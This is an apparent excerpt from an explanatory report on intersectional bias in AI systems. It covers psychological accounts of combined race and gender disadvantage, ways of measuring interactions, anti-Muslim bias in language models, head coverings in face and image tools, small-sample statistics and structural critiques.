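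Part of this difference is expected, because a paper that tests a model has less reason to discuss laws than an opinion piece does. Smith and colleagues reply that researchers still choose where to end their explanations, and that blaming a dataset leaves out the social conditions that produced it. They also point out that journalists' articles are not the same as Black people's own views, and suggest studying social media, where Black users describe the problems themselves.

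### What a useful poll would need

A representative poll that reported results for Black women separately could show how many have had these experiences, which workshops and interviews cannot. According to one article that Smith and colleagues cite, Black students were more than twice as likely as their white or Latino classmates to be falsely accused of using AI to write schoolwork. That figure does not show whether Black girls face more or fewer of these accusations than Black boys.

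Ordinary polls usually include too few Black women to measure their views precisely. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans would include about 70 Black women. If half of them said that a voice assistant often misunderstood them, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. Pollsters would need to recruit extra Black women to get a more precise estimate, and a poll of adults would still exclude girls.

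A woman answering a survey can report whether a platform deleted her post, whether it gave a reason, and whether she changes how she speaks to a voice assistant. She has no way to find out whether an algorithm hides her posts because she is a Black woman, so if a pollster asks her that, her answer measures her trust in the platform.

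## How harm is distributed across race, gender and religion

Black women fared worst in some tests of AI systems, while Black men fared worst in others. Psychologists had already found similarly mixed results in how people treat one another, and have proposed competing explanations. Hudson, Myer and Berney (2024), in *Stereotyping, prejudice, and discrimination at the intersection of race and gender*, conclude that some evidence supports each explanation, so the useful question is when each applies.

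### Four accounts of combined disadvantage

The simplest account is that disadvantages add up. If a system disadvantages both Black people and women, Black women would fare worst, by the sum of the two disadvantages. If it disadvantages Black people but favours women, Black men would fare worst. According to *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025), most work on fairness in AI is closer to this account than to the idea that identities interact.

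It is reasonable to start by assuming that the effects of separate identities add together. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) examined American survey answers from 2017 to 2021 and found that the answers of groups combining several identities were close to what adding the separate identities' effects would predict. Groups still became more distinctive as identities combined, and their squared distance from the average American was 2.5 times as large with three features as with one. These results describe people's own survey answers, not harms done to them.

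Another account, which follows Crenshaw, is that a combination of identities can create a distinct harm. If so, Black women's results will differ from the sum of the separate effects of race and gender, or they will face a stereotype that neither white women nor Black men face. The combined effect can also benefit Black women. Hudson and colleagues cite research in which Black women who led assertively escaped the backlash that white women faced, and other research in which observers punished Black women leaders doubly for failure.

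In 2008 the psychologists Valerie Purdie-Vaughns and Richard Eibach proposed a third account, intersectional invisibility. Americans tend to picture a man when they think of Black people and a white woman when they think of women, so Black women fit neither image. Purdie-Vaughns and Eibach predicted that others would therefore forget Black women or leave them out, but would also direct less open hostility at them. In experiments that tested memory for who had said what, participants remembered Black women less often and less accurately than they remembered other people. The effect depends on whom people see as typical of a group. Americans tend to picture a woman when they think of Asian people, and in that case Asian men show signs of invisibility.

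Jim Sidanius and other psychologists argue that men of a subordinate group are the main targets of racial discrimination, because men compete with rival men for status and resources. If so, the racial gap should be larger among men than among women. In a simulated shooting task, white participants showed a bias towards shooting Black men but not Black women. In an experiment with job applications, three extra years of experience narrowed the callback gap for Arab women and widened it for Arab men. Hudson and colleagues caution that researchers have mostly tested this theory in settings where men are the default, which makes a larger gap among men more likely.

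### Which account fits which results

| Task | Worst-treated group | Account that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender from a photograph, 2018 | Darker-skinned women | Distinct harm |
| False matches in British police searches | Black women | Distinct harm |
| GPT-4's advice about named people | Black women, on average | Adding up, with larger gaps in some requests |
| Missed disease in chest X-rays | Often Black women | Adding up |
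| Linking names with womanhood or Blackness in word embeddings | Black women | Invisibility |
| Gemini's pictures of "a person" | Black women and men | None clearly, as both were missing |
| Speech recognition | Black men | Men as main targets |
| Ranking résumés by similarity | Black men | Men as main targets |
| GPT-3.5's résumé scores | Black men | Men as main targets |

No single explanation accounts for all the results in the table. The résumé results resemble what psychologists have found with human employers, as one would expect of models trained on human writing.

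The resemblance does not show a shared cause. Speech recognition software may make more errors with Black men because of dialect, not competition for status. Face recognition software may also misidentify Black women for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

Researchers can also easily choose an account after seeing a result, because almost any pattern will fit one of the four. A fair test therefore needs a prediction made in advance. A newer theory, the lens-based account, makes this easier because it specifies when race or gender should matter more. For example, observers should pay more attention to gender when the subject is childcare. To test a language model, a researcher could first write down whether the race gap or the gender gap should be larger for a childcare job and for a warehouse job, then send the model the same names for both.

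### Adding gaps and multiplying ratios

Testing whether a combination creates a distinct harm requires a prediction of what race and gender would do separately. There are two common ways to calculate it, and they can disagree. Suppose a system has these error rates:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1% | 4% |
| Women | 3% | 12% |

Among white people, being a woman adds 2 percentage points. Among men, being Black adds 3. Adding both gaps to white men's rate gives a prediction for Black women:

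1 + 2 + 3 = 6%

The actual rate is 12 percent, so there is an excess of 6 points. But being a woman also triples the rate among white people, and being Black quadruples it among men. Multiplying the ratios gives a different prediction:

1 × 3 × 4 = 12%

On this scale there is no excess. Researchers who use odds (the number of errors divided by the number of correct results) would predict 11.3 percent and find a very small excess.

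All of these calculations are correct, so anyone who reports an interaction should state whether it was measured by adding gaps or by comparing ratios. Adding is more useful for deciding how many people need help, because it shows that 60 more Black women in every 1,000 face an error than expected from the separate race and gender gaps. Ratios are more useful for asking whether race changes the risk by the same proportion for women as for men.

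Ratios become unreliable when the lowest rate is close to zero, as the results from *Gender Shades* show. The last row of the table is for the British police software at a threshold of 0.75.

| System | Predicted by adding | Predicted by multiplying | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, darker-skinned women | 18.8% | 284% | 34.7% |
| Face++, darker-skinned women | 5.9% | 5.3% | 34.5% |
| Microsoft, darker-skinned women | 7.7% | Cannot be calculated | 20.8% |
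| British police search, Black women | 7.8% | 12.4% | 38.5% |

The prediction for IBM is an impossible 284 percent because its error rate for lighter-skinned men was only 0.3 percent, at most a few photographs. Microsoft made no errors with those men, so a prediction based on multiplication can't be calculated. The Face++ and police results are stronger evidence of a distinct harm because the actual rate is far above both predictions.

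Many audits of language models skip this step and check only whether a combined group fares worse than each of its parts. In the invented example, that test would flag a rate of 6 percent for Black women because it is higher than 3 and 4, even though the separate gaps fully account for it. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, built 150 artificial datasets with no interactions and checked 738 pairs of identities in each. The usual test wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset. Their own method, which compares each pair with the sum of its parts, flagged an average of 0.09.

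In one study, 13 openly available models answered questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian people who differed in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. On average, the combined effect of two characteristics differed from the sum of their separate effects in only 3.0 percent of pairs under the study's test, compared with 7.1 percent under the usual test. The strongest interaction in every model was between gender identity and sexual orientation. The study did not cover race, and it measured what models assume about people rather than harm, but it gives reason to doubt older claims about Black women that rest on the usual test.

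*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that disadvantages by caste or race, income, college and disability accumulated in the explanations that language models wrote for science students. Separate effects added together would produce the same pattern, so this accumulation is not by itself evidence of a distinct harm from the combination.

Measuring the effects of race and gender separately can also overstate who is harmed. Suppose doctors refer 90 percent of white men, white women and Black men for a heart test, but only 80 percent of Black women. With equal numbers in each group, the average gap is 5 points between women and men and 5 points between Black and white patients. A reader would conclude that doctors undertreat white women and Black men too, when only Black women are affected. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* reports that Bowleg and Bauer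 identified a problem with adding separate effects when they re-examined a real study of heart referrals.

Black women can be treated badly even when a study finds no interaction between race and gender, because they can still face the separate penalties for each. *Understanding unequal ageing* points out that differences in health between groups defined by combinations of such traits are typically large, even though most of the difference comes from adding up separate effects.

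### Religion in language models

The best-known evidence on religion is about GPT-3, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, had it complete the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times and counted a completion as violent if it contained a word from a list that included "shooting" and "bomb". By that measure, 66 percent of the completions were violent, compared with 13 to 15 percent when the opening mentioned Christians. Asked to complete an analogy, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with terrorism 23 percent of the time.

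The word list was crude enough to count a story about shots of vodka as violent, because it included "shot". But Abid and colleagues used the same list for every religion, so its crudeness is unlikely to explain such a large gap. They also found that adding praise to the prompt reduced violent completions, which fell to 20 percent with the six most effective adjectives, such as "hard-working". The adjectives also steered the stories towards related topics, such as money after "luxurious", which makes praise a poor general remedy.

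*Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021) tested gender, religion and disability together, but not race, and found a strong bias against Muslims and only a minor gender bias. Combining these categories had unpredictable effects, and larger models were no better. According to *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), Hemmatian and Varshney found in 2022 that models still showed bias in response to common Muslim names after further training had corrected the openly biased answers.

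The worst-treated religious group varies between tests and is not always Muslims. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) examined models that fill in missing words. In English models, Catholics, Presbyterians and Protestants were among the religious groups with the highest bias scores for the United States and Britain, even though Christians are the majority religious group there. These models may associate Christians with offensive language, or the score may partly measure something else, such as how often people argue about a religion online.

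Evidence on newer chatbots is limited. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a promising test of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. The test changes only a person's religion in requests about hiring, loans, content moderation and refugee claims. But the paper labels the numbers in its main results table "illustrative placeholders", so it does not yet show how these models treat Muslims.

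None of these tests reports results for Black Muslim women, and no published test of a current language model appears to do so. Tests that count violent words may also miss much of the bias against Muslim women of any race, because common stereotypes portray Muslim men as violent but Muslim women as submissive and in need of rescue. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes research in which non-Muslim Americans' stereotypes of "Muslims" shared 80 percent of their traits with stereotypes of Muslim men and 20 percent with those of Muslim women. For stereotypes of Christians, the figures were 60 percent for men and 50 percent for women. A request about "two Muslims" may therefore mostly test how a model portrays men.

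This fits the invisibility account, and a Black Muslim woman may be even further from the typical image. *IndiBias* (2024) shows one way to investigate this, by measuring how closely language models link names with words about careers, family or violence. It compares separate lists of 14 names each for Hindu and Muslim women and men. A version for Black Muslim women would need names that readers recognise as Black, Muslim and female, or would have to state all three identities.

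### Head coverings in face and image systems

The study closest to this group is Solyst and colleagues' fashion workshop with five Black Muslim girls, in which ChatGPT misrepresented hijabs and abayas. They also report that malfunctioning safety systems stopped the girls from making some of the pictures they wanted, which shows that filters meant to prevent harm can also exclude people. It is unclear whether the filters blocked these girls more often than others.

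Some photo tools remove the hijab. *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (Moazzam, 2026), a letter to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, describes tests of 25 paid services that produce portraits from a user's photographs. When the researcher uploaded pictures of women in hijabs, 22 services replaced the hijab with invented hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results. The women had not asked for their hijabs to be removed, and the services offered no way to prevent it.

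The letter does not give the number of photographs or the women's race. It also does not report a comparison with hats or turbans, so the tools may remove anything that covers hair. Either way, a woman who wears a hijab for religious reasons may be unable to use the resulting picture of herself.

Image software can also treat the hijab as a sign of ethnicity. *VisBias* (2025) asked several models to describe pictures of people. "Hijab" was among the words that distinguished descriptions of women from those of white men, and also distinguished descriptions of Middle Eastern people. The models may only have described what the pictures showed. But if a model associates the hijab mainly with the Middle East, it may be less likely to depict Black women wearing one.

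In India, people have used image generators to target Muslim women. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate examined 1,326 AI-made images and videos posted by 297 public accounts between May 2023 and May 2025. Sexualised depictions of Muslim women drew the most engagement, with more than 6.7 million interactions, according to Al Jazeera. This evidence concerns how people use the tools and is not specific to Black women.

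Face recognition appears to have no published error rate for Black women who wear headscarves. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) stated that nobody had investigated how head coverings affect face recognition. According to the paper, a scarf that covers only hair is likely to have little effect, but one that hides the eyebrows or cheeks or casts a dark shadow on the face is likely to worsen performance.

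A later test of a door-entry system illustrates how little evidence there is. *Two-Factor Authentication Smart Entryway Using Modified LBPH Algorithm* (2025) reports results for three people. The system recognised a user wearing a head covering with 45 percent confidence and a user without one with 51 percent. With a model designed for partly hidden faces, confidence was 55 percent for the user with the head covering and 48 percent for the other. Because the comparison involves two different people, it cannot separate the effect of the head covering from other differences between their faces.

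Research on hair provides indirect evidence that headscarves could plausibly affect the accuracy of face recognition. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) found in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* that the accuracy gap between women and men largely disappeared when they balanced the photographs so that hair covered similar amounts of women's and men's faces. This held for both white and African American faces and for two recognition programs. Headscarves also change how much of a face is visible, so they could explain part of a gap that an auditor had attributed to race or religion.

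Head coverings may affect hiring software too. The blogger janicejnice describes a 2021 study which found that changes to job applicants' videos, such as different backgrounds, added glasses and head coverings, affected an AI system's evaluation. The post does not give the size or direction of the effect for head coverings.

### Why the data run out

Every identity added to an analysis divides the data further. Suppose a company has test photographs of 10,000 people. If 7 percent are Black women, it has photographs of 700 Black women. If 2 percent of those women are Muslim, it has photographs of 14 Black Muslim women, and fewer still who wear a headscarf.

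In groups this small, chance can greatly distort the measured error rate. If a system makes 2 errors on 20 people, the measured rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent, which is too wide to show whether the system works well for that group. With 20 errors on 200 people, the interval narrows to about 6 to 15 percent. Some of the evidence on Black women comes from groups closer to 20 than to 200, such as the 24 darker-skinned women in the exam-monitoring records.

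Interactions are even harder to measure because the calculation combines four uncertain rates. If each rate in the invented example were based on 100 people, the margin of error on the 6-point excess would be about 8 points, so the true excess could plausibly be zero. With 1,000 people per group, the margin would be about 3 points.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. A researcher who tests 738 pairs of identities at the usual 5 percent significance level should expect about 37 of them even if no real disparities exist. Correcting for this requires stronger evidence for each pair, which is hardest to get for small groups.

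The most direct remedy is to recruit more people from the group in question. This works if the extra participants resemble the people the system will be used on. Religion adds a difficulty, because people may have good reasons not to disclose it to an employer or the police.

Researchers who test language models can write as many descriptions of a group as they need, which isn't possible with real faces, voices or medical histories. Rahul and colleagues had too little data in their main sample to detect an interaction between caste and class. When they changed these identities within otherwise identical descriptions, they found the interaction in 12 of the 13 models.

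Another remedy is statistical pooling, which uses data from larger groups to help estimate results for a small one. *Differences in mental health inequalities based on university attendance* describes a widely used version called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). It groups people by several identities at once, then separates what each identity predicts on its own from what remains for each group.

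Suppose the results for other groups predict an error rate of 6 percent for the 20 people above. Their observed rate was 10 percent, but because there are so few of them, a pooled estimate might be about 7 percent. If there had been 2,000 people with 200 errors, the estimate would be close to 10 percent.

Pooling makes estimates for small groups less erratic, but it can hide the harm that Crenshaw described. If the system fails Black Muslim women in a way that it fails nobody else, pulling their rate towards the prediction from other groups will understate the problem. Pooling also does not prevent false alarms. In Rahul and colleagues' artificial questionnaire data, MAIHDA flagged at least one interaction that did not exist in 73 percent or more of the datasets, compared with 20 percent for their own method. They designed both the method and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would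 be useful.

### Power and institutions

Some scholars object that even a complete breakdown of results by subgroup would miss the purpose of intersectionality. Crenshaw wrote about courts and employers whose rules shut Black women out, while many audits reduce the idea to a statistical interaction. Hudson and colleagues argue that researchers who do this neglect history and power. *Intersectionality in quantitative research* reports a similar concern that the idea is becoming detached from Black feminist theory as it spreads to other fields.

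Black feminist theory, as Schelenz (2025) explains in *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence*, treats race and gender as systems of power that institutions maintain, and asks whom those institutions treat as normal. An analysis based on it can address questions that error rates cannot answer, such as why British police chiefs restored the software's lower threshold after learning of the bias, and whether police should use the software. A face search with equal error rates could still do more harm to Black women if police used it mainly in Black neighbourhoods.

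Researchers who count subgroups reply that they use categories provisionally to find inequalities, and do not treat race or gender as natural or fixed. *Understanding unequal ageing* adds that intersectionality is mainly a framework for understanding difference and power, so no single statistical test can prove or refute it. Crenshaw's own cases also included counts, such as Moore's figures on promotions at the helicopter company.

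Counts by group rarely explain a gap, but without them a company can point to a good average and deny the gap. The structural approach also has limits. Schelenz notes that Black feminist work has paid less attention to religion than to race, gender and class, and that describing a group's experience can make the group seem more uniform than it is.

In 2009, the psychologist Elizabeth Cole offered a way to combine the approaches by suggesting that researchers ask who is included in a category, what role inequality plays and where there are similarities. An auditor examining a hiring system trained on current employees would check how many of those employees are Black women, whether past hiring decisions kept other Black women out, and whether Black men or Latinas lose out for the same reason. Each answer could point to a different remedy, such as changing the training examples, the employer's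 hiring practices or a requirement that affects several groups.

Schelenz likewise recommends pursuing structural change alongside smaller improvements. For police face searches, a smaller improvement would be publishing error rates, and a structural change would be giving someone outside the police the power to set the threshold.
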